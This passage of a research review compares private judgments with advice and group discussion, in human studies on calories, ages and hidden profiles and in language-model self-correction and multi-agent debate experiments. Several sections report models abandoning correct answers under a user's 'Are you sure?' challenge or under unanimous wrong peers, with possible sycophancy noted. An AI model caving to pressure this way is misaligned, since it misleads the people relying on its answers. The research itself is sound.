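Some groups can make accurate estimates without first collecting private answers. Mayer and Kimmerle, in *Minimizing Social Biases in Group Judgments with Sequential Collaboration*, study a process modelled on Wikipedia, in which one person enters an estimate and each later person either adjusts it or leaves it alone. The estimates become more accurate along the chain, with results comparable to averaging independent judgments. The information cascades in the theoretical model do not seem to occur here. One likely reason is that people can pass on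 small corrections to a number, which they can't do when choosing between Madrid and Rome.

Research on advice comes closer to testing the effect of answering privately first. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the Judge-Advisor System in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* and compared judges who settled on an answer before seeing any advice with judges who saw the advice first. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that the set-up is meant to separate the effect of advice from that of social contact. Judges and advisers have no chance to persuade or embarrass each other because the judge only reads the advisers' written recommendations.

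With numerical questions, researchers usually work out how far the judge moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A judge who first says 100, reads advice of 140 and ends at 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. If judge and adviser are equally good and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5. People typically give 0.3 to 0.4. Psychologists call this underweighting *egocentric discounting*, and Treffenstädt describes it as one of the most robust findings in the field. It appears in experts and novices, and persists when judges get feedback on their performance.

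This resembles the stubborn mistake from the Bayesian example, so answering privately first might do harm by giving people an answer they are then reluctant to change.

### Estimating the calories in an unknown food

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, studied what happens when people have no initial opinion to hold on to. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half of them read the name of the food, gave an estimate, saw five estimates drawn at random from those of earlier participants, and then gave a final answer. The other students, whom the paper calls "blindfolded", never learned what the food was. They saw a letter in place of its name, along with six earlier participants' estimates, and based their answer on those estimates alone.

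The blindfolded students did better, although they did not know what they were estimating. The table gives the average error in calories for the paper's three studies.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, before any advice | 91.2 | not collected | not collected |
| Final estimate, food's name known from the start | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Blindfolded estimate | 66.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 |
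| Estimate after the blindfold came off | – | – | 66.2 |
| Plain average of the available estimates | about 55 | about 54 | about 57 |

Advice helped the students who had answered first, but much less than it could have. They kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. With six opinions available, including their own, they did about as well as the average of two random opinions. They were also more confident than the blindfolded students, putting the chance that an answer was close at 56%, compared with 47%.

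It would be easy to conclude that answering first did the damage, but the second study points elsewhere. This time none of the 89 students gave a first estimate. Those who knew the name of the food saw it together with six opinions and answered once. Their average error was 76.0, almost the same as the 76.2 of the earlier students who had written an estimate down first, and the blindfolded students beat them by the same margin as before. What hurt was knowing enough to have an opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people form a view of their own even when nobody asks for it, and then favour the advice that lies close to it. Leaving out the written answer gets rid of the record but not the bias. (The comparison is between two separate groups of students, so it can't rule out a small effect of the writing.)

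In the third study, of 92 students, the blindfolded ones made an estimate from five opinions before learning the name of the food, and could then revise it. About four in five did, often by a lot. Their average error hardly changed, though their confidence rose from 44% to 60%. They remained clearly more accurate than students who had known the name from the start, so in this case it worked better to see others' opinions before forming one's own.

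The students are unlikely to have clung to their own estimates to save face, since they worked alone at a computer on neutral questions, nobody else would see their estimates, and they earned money for accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel attribute this to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but seeing only a number from everyone else. Treffenstädt mentions another possibility, that people believe their own opinions are better. If the first explanation is right, the problem extends to any agent that can see its own reasoning but only its peers' answers. Kelly's advice to keep the original evidence in view would make this imbalance worse unless the peers also supply their reasons.

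The calorie studies are strong evidence against the idea that having one's own view makes a person a better listener. But their setup rewarded listening about as much as any could. The advisers were honest, knew as much as the students did, and had made their estimates separately, so a student's own estimate should have received only about a sixth of the weight. If someone had filled the list with false numbers, a blindfolded student could have done little more than discard the odd outlier. The blindfolded students also succeeded because of private answers, which other people had given while looking at the name of the food.

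People can also rely less on an answer they have already formed. In a second paper from the same year, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that participants stuck to their first opinions when they answered from their own perspective. When they took another person's perspective, they weighted all the opinions more evenly and were more accurate.

### Guessing ages from photographs

Five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) directly compared people who received advice before forming any view with people who made a judgment first, then received advice and revised. The comparison favours answering first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of these experiments, in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph.

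One of these was an online survey of 605 people. Half read the advice before they saw the photograph. The others saw the photograph, guessed, read the advice and could then change their guess. The experimenters presented the advice as one other participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was more accurate than it appeared. People who read the advice first trusted it less. They started from that number and moved away from it, up or down, and fewer of their guesses were close to it. Rader and colleagues call this the *push-away effect*. In another of their studies, people who got the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further clues.

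The other experiment, with 1,232 people, included bad advice. Some participants read, for example, that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who guessed before seeing the advice were less influenced by such numbers than those who saw them first. They also made more use of good advice and were more accurate overall. With either order, people were more accurate than with no advice.

This result is compatible with the calorie studies because the two sets of experiments compare different things. Rader's participants all eventually saw the photograph and formed an opinion, and forming it before the advice arrived was better than forming it afterwards. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded students had no opinion when they combined the estimates, but they had five or six to compare, so an extreme number stood out. Rader's advice-first participants had a single number and nothing to check it against.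 A private answer is most useful when advice is scarce or possibly bad, because it gives the judge a second number, and it does the most harm when there is plenty of good advice.

Even in the age experiments, people who answered first were not open to all advice. They trusted and followed advice close to their own guess, but tended to ignore advice far from it. Distant advice might be absurd, but only distant advice can correct a large mistake. Close advice also carries a risk. In experiments with advisers of varying quality, *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* finds that hearing an adviser agree with one's first opinion can worsen overconfidence, because people tend to be too sure of themselves to begin with.

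People who think through a decision before asking for advice may also make that advice less useful. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have engaged deeply with a decision have their own view readily in mind, so they are more likely to mention it when they ask for help. The adviser then starts from that view. Their earlier paper, *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), found that people who reveal their own view gain less from averaging it with the advice, because the two share some of the same errors. For a private answer to help both sides, it has to stay private until the adviser has answered too.

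### When each person holds different facts

Everyone has roughly the same kind of knowledge about calories and ages. But groups often have to decide when each member knows something the others don't, and in those cases their private answers can be unanimous and wrong.

Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three members know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each member therefore privately prefers B, and B wins the vote three to nil, although the members' combined information shows that A is better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985 and found that discussion often fails to uncover the better candidate. Groups spend much of their time on facts that everyone already knows, and may never mention the facts that could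 change the decision.

Sharing the missing facts may still not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) looked for a cause in the individual rather than in group discussion, and proposed that people judge new information by how well it fits the preference they already have. For example, a committee member who has settled on B might consider another strength of A minor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite this work as evidence that egocentric discounting extends beyond numbers. By their account, participants who had first chosen one of three options made less use of other group members' opinions, and so improved their final choice less.

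The dissertation *Cognitive Independence And Cohesion In Decision-making Groups* measured independence of mind with a questionnaire and gave groups a murder mystery built as a hidden profile. Greater independence was associated with more exchange of new information, which was associated with solving the mystery. These are correlations, and a habit of independent thought is not the same as a recorded verdict. Still, they suggest that a group needs the facts and reasons its members found in private more than it needs to know which candidates they prefer.

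Across these experiments, private answers help whoever pools them more than the people who give them. They keep one person's mistake from spreading and let the pooler choose a formula that suits the question. But a person who has already answered may discount five opinions as good as their own. One way to avoid this is to have someone who hasn't answered combine the answers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a panel of physicians who drew up guidelines for gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator was in effect blindfolded, because he or she could not express an opinion and only combined the members' ratings with an averaging formula. That works when the members' errors differ. If the panel had faced a hidden profile, the ratings would have shared the same mistake and averaging would not have removed it, so the administrator would have needed to collect the members' facts as well as their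 ratings.

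## What a second private look adds, in people and in language models

Averaging several people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. The errors in one person's two estimates can cancel too, if the second is more than a copy of the first. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008) by asking people general-knowledge questions and then asking for a second guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A longer gap between the guesses increased the benefit, which Vul and Pashler attributed to the second guess depending less on the first.

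### Two guesses from one person

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, compared two ways of getting the second guess. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students then guessed again without seeing their earlier dates. The other half saw their earlier dates and had to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too late or too early, and guess again.

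| First estimate averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same person's plain second guess | 0.3 |
| The same person's second guess after looking for faults | 4.1 |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1 |

Plain repetition was worth almost nothing. Looking for faults was worth a little over half as much as asking another person, though it made about a quarter of the students less accurate. (The fault-finders also had a different incentive, because only the better of their two guesses counted towards a prize. When Herzog and Hertwig repeated the plain version with that incentive, the gain was still only 0.7 points.)

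The improvement came from averaging the two dates, not from switching to the second one. The fault-finders' second guesses were only 4.5 years closer than their first, compared with a typical error of about 130 years, and that difference could have been chance. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone first guesses 1820. A second guess of 1750 is much worse, but the average of the two is 1785, which is closer than 1820. The average would beat the first guess for any second guess between 1740 and 1820. A private revision usually replaces the old answer with the new one, so it loses this benefit. Answers to a multiple-choice question, such as Madrid and Rome, can't be averaged at all.

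Far more data come from a Dutch casino chain. Each winter from 2013 to 2015 it invited visitors to guess how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a large champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 players a year guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But the average of ten guesses from one person was still less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people.

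The reason is that part of a person's error stays the same from guess to guess. Call the variance of this personal bias B and the variance of the random noise in each guess N, and leave aside any bias that everybody shares. Endless guesses from one person remove the noise but leave B. One guess each from T people leaves (B + N)/T. The two are equal when

T = 1 + N/B.

In the casino data, the squared error a person repeated in every guess (B) was about twice the squared error that varied between guesses (N). Averaging unlimited guesses from one person would therefore be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half people. A vote among one language model's repeated answers is limited in the same way.

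Waiting seemed to help the casino's players. Averaging a player's two guesses cut the squared error by 16% to 18% when the player submitted them together, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. This isn't strong evidence for private revision, because players could talk to each other between visits, and some later guesses may have included other people's views. Van Dolder and van den Assem also mention that Steegen et al. (2014) found no benefit from delay in a preregistered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment.

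### Asking a language model to check itself

When a model revises its own answer without new information, researchers call it *intrinsic self-correction*. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to do this on reasoning problems and sometimes became less accurate. According to Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, they also showed that many reported successes had relied on experimenters using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that method, revision cannot lower accuracy, because the model never gets a chance to change a correct answer.

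Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) collected results for 29 open-weight models on yes/no reading questions, school arithmetic, and problems about cause and effect. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 with reading questions but only 19 of the 54 with the other two tasks.

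Some of the gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, went from 17% to 43% on the arithmetic. It abandoned 19% of its correct answers, but it had few of them to lose. Among *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, one small version of DeepSeek-R1 abandoned only 4% of its correct arithmetic answers, corrected 48% of its wrong ones and gained 6.5 points. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which first got 92% of the same problems right, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones. About half of its first attempts had also run out of space before they finished, so for many problems the second attempt was partly a chance to finish the first.

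How much a second look helps depends largely on how easily a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to set each variable to true or false so that a long formula came out true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but straightforward to check. A second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100% correct.

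On questions without such a check, models spoiled about as many answers on the second look as they corrected. On very hard multiple-choice questions written by experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions and spoiled 9.3%. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%. These results fit the student experiment, in which looking for a specific fault helped much more than just answering again.

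Reasoning models also usually check their work before they give a first answer, which leaves less for a separate revision to find. *First Try Matters* (2025) divides their written reasoning at the first point where a possible answer appears. The text after that point made up 17% to 48% of the reasoning but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected just five failed answers, all by fixing the format. Much stronger models have come out since, and their checks may be better.

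Revising only the doubtful answers would avoid much of the damage. Zhang trained a classifier to identify them from signals in the first response, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, one model's accuracy was 81% without revision, 72% when it revised every answer and 86% when it revised only the answers the classifier selected. On the cause-and-effect problems, revising every answer raised another model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56% because the useful changes were blocked. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory.

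### Five agents reconsidering alone or with peers

Hao and colleagues measured how many changes of mind in a debate would have happened without one. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and complete records exist for 1,040 of them, or 5,200 individual answers. The copies then answered only the disputed questions again, in three parallel versions. Each copy saw its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. The table measures computation in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

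| | Disputed answers changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Copies changed 37% of the disputed answers when they reconsidered alone. An observer who saw only the debate would have credited those changes to the peers. Of the answers that copies changed after seeing their peers' answers, 55% also changed when the copy reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer.

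Reconsidering alone corrected 727 answers, spoiled 452 and replaced 744 wrong answers with other wrong ones. The correction rate was 22% and the cave rate 24%, so reconsidering breaks even when about 48% of the answers start out right. The copies gained because only 37% of their disputed answers were right at the start. A single copy was right on 75% of all the questions, so it would have lost a lot of accuracy if it had reconsidered every answer at the same two rates, though the rates would probably have been lower on questions where all five agreed. Disagreement among the private answers was an easy way to tell where a second look was worthwhile.

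Seeing the peers' reasoning raised individual accuracy by nearly 4 points more than reconsidering alone, but the majority vote was equally accurate either way. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. A designer who plans to take a vote gains nothing from the extra tokens, but someone who relies on one agent's answer might benefit.

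To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the copies reconsidered alone. After seeing only their peers' answers, the copies switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Half of the copies that had kept a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, so adopting a peer's answer could not have corrected them.

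In a separate test, the researchers chose the peers' answers themselves and showed them to copies that had started out wrong. The share of copies that reached the right answer was 6% when none of the four peers had it, 14% when one did, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. On 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed vulnerable, it adopted a lone peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, and 87% when the peer added a plausible but false explanation.

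Hao and colleagues then took the agents most likely to switch and told them to re-evaluate the question independently and change their answer only for a concrete reason. Both helpful and harmful switches became rarer, but accuracy did not detectably improve. The agents could already see their peers' answers, so this did not test private revision.

Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same exam, the rate was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often (47.83%) when it could see its peers' answers. Each figure covers only the questions on which that model's own copies disagreed (141 for DeepSeek), so the two models were not reconsidering the same set of questions.

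The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt showed its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to "reconsider". Fresh runs that didn't include an earlier answer disagreed with each other 22.4% of the time. Showing the model its earlier answer seems to have made it less likely to give a different one, and the word "reconsider" partly offset that effect.

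### Room to reason in the second reply

Lee found that the same challenge can lower or raise a model's accuracy, depending on how much the model may write before it answers again. The experiment tested four small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on exam questions from MMLU and school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each model first chose one of four options without writing any reasoning. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a response up to a fixed length and chose again.

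| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Accuracy at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even point | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 |
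| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 86% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

The break-even rule accounts for the reversal in Qwen3-4B's exam results. With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43.2% of the 34.0% of answers it had got wrong, a gain of 14.7 points, and abandoned 13.6% of the 66.0% it had got right, a loss of 9.0 points. The difference is the 5.7 points in the table. With 96 tokens, it gained 4.2 points and lost 5.5. The rule has to fit these results because it only adds up the same changes in another way, but it shows where the improvement came from. The longer limit more than tripled the correction rate and raised the cave rate by much less.

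Short token limits therefore make models look less able to correct themselves than they are. At 96 tokens, only Qwen3-8B's loss was larger than chance would readily explain, but at 1,024 tokens all three gains were. Cutting replies off was harmful even at the longer limit. Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of its correct answers in the few replies that were cut off, compared with 12% in complete replies, though harder questions may also have needed longer replies. Even with the longer limit, the model abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

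The experiment is weaker evidence about private revision than these numbers suggest. The user's challenge counts as exposure, so some of the caving may be sycophancy, and some of the correcting may come from taking the remark as a hint. More importantly, the models had no chance to reason until the longer reply, after they had already answered once, and Lee did not test how well they would have done with the 1,024 tokens at the start. A model that has already reasoned its way to a private answer may gain much less from a second look. All the questions were multiple choice, and Lee switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so larger reasoning models may also behave differently.

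### Revising one answer or asking again

A second look uses tokens that the model could put toward a fresh attempt. Mirzaei compared the two uses at equal token counts. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each worked on 150 school arithmetic problems and 150 competition problems. For every method, Mirzaei counted the tokens generated and calculated how accurate a majority vote among separate attempts would be with the same number of tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model's arithmetic results show the pattern.

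| Method | Tokens generated | Accuracy | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 295 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Three rounds of criticising and rewriting | 1,436 | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Three forced rounds of reflecting and retrying | 1,956 | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Eight attempts, with the model choosing the best | 2,404 | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Debate among three copies | 2,681 | 86.7% | 89.0% |

In 36 comparisons across models and problem sets, no method reliably beat the vote, and in ten the method did reliably worse. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its answer, was no better than a single attempt in any setting, despite using about five times as many tokens. Even in the largest model, it trailed the vote by 3.6 and 6.3 points. Debate, which Mirzaei tested only in the two smaller models, trailed the vote by 2 to 6 points, but with 150 questions those gaps were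 too small to be sure of.

The weak point was the models' judgement of their own work. In one method, the model wrote eight solutions and picked the best. Mirzaei also took the most common answer among the same eight, and it scored 5 to 17 points higher than the model's pick for the two smaller models. For the largest model, the gap was only 1 to 2 points, which could be chance. Another method let the model decide whether to revise, but the smallest model judged all its answers correct and never revised any.

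Hao and colleagues did not compare reconsidering with taking a larger vote, but their token counts give a rough idea of how much larger that vote could have been. Five copies reconsidering a disputed question used about as many tokens as six fresh answers would have. Nobody knows whether six more votes would have matched the 1.1-point gain from reconsidering, so the gain shows only that a second look is better than stopping after the first vote.

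Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested larger models on harder problems than Mirzaei did and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Sequential Edge*. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with the attempts either separate or each building on the ones before it. Models that built on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on a set of 30 mathematics problems, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six linked attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones.

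That gap is too large to take as a measure of better judgement. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is often too few for a competition problem. A linked attempt could continue unfinished work, while every separate attempt had to start again under the same limit. The advantage was usually below 5 points on the science questions, which probably need less working, though it was 10 to 15 points for Qwen3-235B. Sharma and Chopra also matched the maximum number of tokens, not the number the models used, and they combined the linked attempts by a vote. Their results support giving a model enough tokens to finish, and perhaps letting it build on partial work, but they don't show that it should reopen a finished answer.

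Training may make a second look more useful. *PAG* (2025) describes a way to train a model to check and correct its own solutions. A Qwen2.5 model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters like Mirzaei's smallest, wrote eight solutions to each competition problem and revised each one once. A vote among the revised solutions was more accurate than a vote among 64 unrevised ones.

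## Experiments with language models that see other models' answers

Multi-agent debate normally begins with each model answering privately. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later studies follow. Several copies of one model exchange full solutions, not just final answers, and can repeat the exchange for several rounds.

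In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculates the total as 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other makes mistakes in its algebra and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, it changes its answer to 560, and after another round, to 595.

After debating, three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT solved 81.8% of arithmetic expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among three copies. On school word problems, the difference between debate and voting was smaller (85.0% against 81.0%) and could have been due to chance. The comparison also favored debate, because the debating copies wrote more than the voting ones. But in some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right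 one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

In experiments with this procedure, every copy of the model answers alone before it reads the others' answers. The experiments therefore test how seeing other answers affects a copy that has already given its own. They can't show whether answering privately first helps, because no group skips that step. Du and colleagues did, however, vary how much weight the prompt gave to a copy's own solution. Prompts that made the copies less likely to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

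### What debate adds to the first vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's benefit comes from voting alone. They had five copies of a small model privately answer seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medical exams, and took a majority vote. They then ran debates of different lengths. In some, every copy read all the others' answers. In others, each copy read only some of the answers, or a central agent combined them.

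| Average accuracy over seven question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five private answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same kind of debate after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

The vote beat every version of debate on average, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from the arithmetic questions, where the vote got 99% right, an agent working alone 81%, and the best debate 76%. On the other six sets combined, the vote and the debate both got about 73%. With Llama, the vote stays about 2 points ahead even without the arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model on two of the sets and found almost no difference between the vote and the best debate. So most of debate's gain over a single agent comes from the vote, and the discussion sometimes takes away part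 of that gain.

They explain this with a mathematical model in which each agent holds a pile of counters for every possible answer. An agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of its counters. After each round, the agent adds one counter to the matching pile for each answer given in that round, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents each start with 7 counters for Madrid, the right answer, and 3 for Rome. Each says Madrid 70% of the time, so on average 3.5 of the five answers are Madrid. An agent that adds them has 10.5 counters out of 15 for Madrid, which is still 70%. Luck moves the figure in any one debate. Four answers of Madrid raise it to 73%, and two lower it to 60%. But if *p* is an agent's belief in the right answer, then its expected value after the next round is its value now:

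E[*p* after the round] = *p* before the round.

The process is a martingale only if the agents whose answers an agent reads assign, on average, as much probability to the right answer as it does. An agent that reads the answers of better-informed peers should improve on average.

Exchanging answers can make the vote less accurate even when the average agent stays as accurate as before, because the agents have all read the same five answers and are no longer independent. In this example, the first vote is right 84% of the time, and a second vote, after one exchange, is right 83% of the time. If each agent starts with a total of one counter instead of ten, split in the same proportions, the answers it reads outweigh its initial view. The average agent is still right 70% of the time, but the second vote is right only 78% of the time.

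The conclusion follows largely from the assumption that agents count answers and never check them. That assumption fits cases where agents see only each other's stances, but it fits the treasure chest problem less well. An agent that reads "175 − 35 = 140 rubies" can see that the step is correct, so agents can switch to correct answers more often than the number of peers giving those answers would predict. Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. By contrast, Hao and colleagues found that individual GPT-4o copies did improve after reading their peers' reasoning.

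If debate doesn't favour correct answers by itself, a designer could try to make it do so. Choi and colleagues first tried this by using the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83% instead of 71%. This gain overstates what better judgement could achieve, because the rule also freezes lucky guesses, and each extra round gives a guessing agent another chance to guess correctly.

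Two versions of debate used the majority's answer in place of an answer key. In one, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the original vote on average, so a designer who trusts the majority that much might as well stop after the first round.

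*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared votes before and after debate in ten different groups of three agents, mixing stronger and weaker models from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After two rounds of debate, the vote was less accurate in all ten groups on everyday-knowledge questions, in seven on MMLU exam questions, and in four on school arithmetic problems. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, while a group with one agent of each kind rose from 58% to 63%. Many of the other changes were only a point or two and may be noise.

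Debate, like a second look, may work best where answers are easy to check. One of the everyday questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". Answers like these are hard to check, so an agent that disagrees with its peers has little basis for choosing except how many of them disagree with it.

Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent in the group had given it. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that promised a payoff for every correct answer and told the agents to maximise it. The prompt didn't make agents abandon correct answers less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

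A designer can also let the agents debate but keep counting their private answers. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a scoring rule. Every private answer earns points at the start. During the debate, an answer gains points when an agent keeps or adopts it and loses points when an agent abandons it. Each successive round counts for less because peer influence builds up, so the rule divides the points by two in the first round of debate and by three in the second. Cui and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier debate methods on eight question sets, with only one round of debate. One version also tells agents to look for flaws in their peers' answers, so the scoring rule may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers warn that this instruction can make models too reluctant to change their answers on easy questions.

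### Drafting alone or improving the first draft

In some multi-agent programs, the agents speak in turn, as in models of information cascades, instead of first answering privately. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with one in which every agent drafts alone. This comparison is the closest test so far of whether a group of models does better when its members answer before seeing one another's answers.

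In the baseline, the first of three agents writes a solution. The second reads it and can then either improve it or propose another, and the third answers after reading the earlier responses, so only the first agent answers privately. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the later agents tended to polish the first draft instead of using the different expertise the program had assigned them. In their alternative, All-Agents Drafting, each agent writes its own solution in the first round, before discussion starts.

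The experiment compared both arrangements on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. All-Agents Drafting raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across seven ways of reaching a group decision. (A summary table gives means of 58.3% and 62.8%, a difference of 4.5 points.) The gain was largest when the agents took a simple vote or ranked the solutions. There was no real gain with majority consensus or with approval voting, in which agents can support as many solutions as they like.

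The group may have improved because it had more answers to choose from, even if writing a draft didn't improve any agent's judgment. Three private drafts give the group three attempts, while the baseline may have only one attempt and two edits of it. Kaesberg and colleagues measured the group's final decision, so their test supports using private drafts to give the group more material. It provides little evidence about whether writing a draft protects an agent's own judgment, and it covers one question set with Llama 3 models from 2024.

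Restricting contact further seemed to help more. In a second method, Collective Improvement, agents also draft alone, then see only the solutions from the previous turn, with no discussion. Accuracy rose 7.4 points over the baseline, averaged over the four voting methods.

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of answers, but variety alone may not explain it. In their experiments, a prompt telling agents to be critical of earlier answers produced just as much variety as Collective Improvement but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Presumably, agents that disagree on instruction add variety without adding information. When agents could share their reasoning but not their solutions, their answers became more alike and accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

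In another test, agents received the group's final solution and could challenge it. On StrategyQA, they challenged it 60% less often when they could also read the discussion behind it. The extra challenges from agents who hadn't read the discussion didn't improve the answers, which weakens the case for using such agents as reviewers. On the reasoning questions, challenges made the solution worse in about 3% of cases, whether or not the agent had seen the discussion.

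### Answering after a unanimous group

Hussain and Nielbo gave a prompt with scripted peers to 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt did not include the answer the model had given alone, so it had no private answer to rely on. In most conditions, the model also had to respond at once, without reasoning.

The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options). The table shows how often models replaced a correct answer with the wrong one their peers gave.

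| The peers' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
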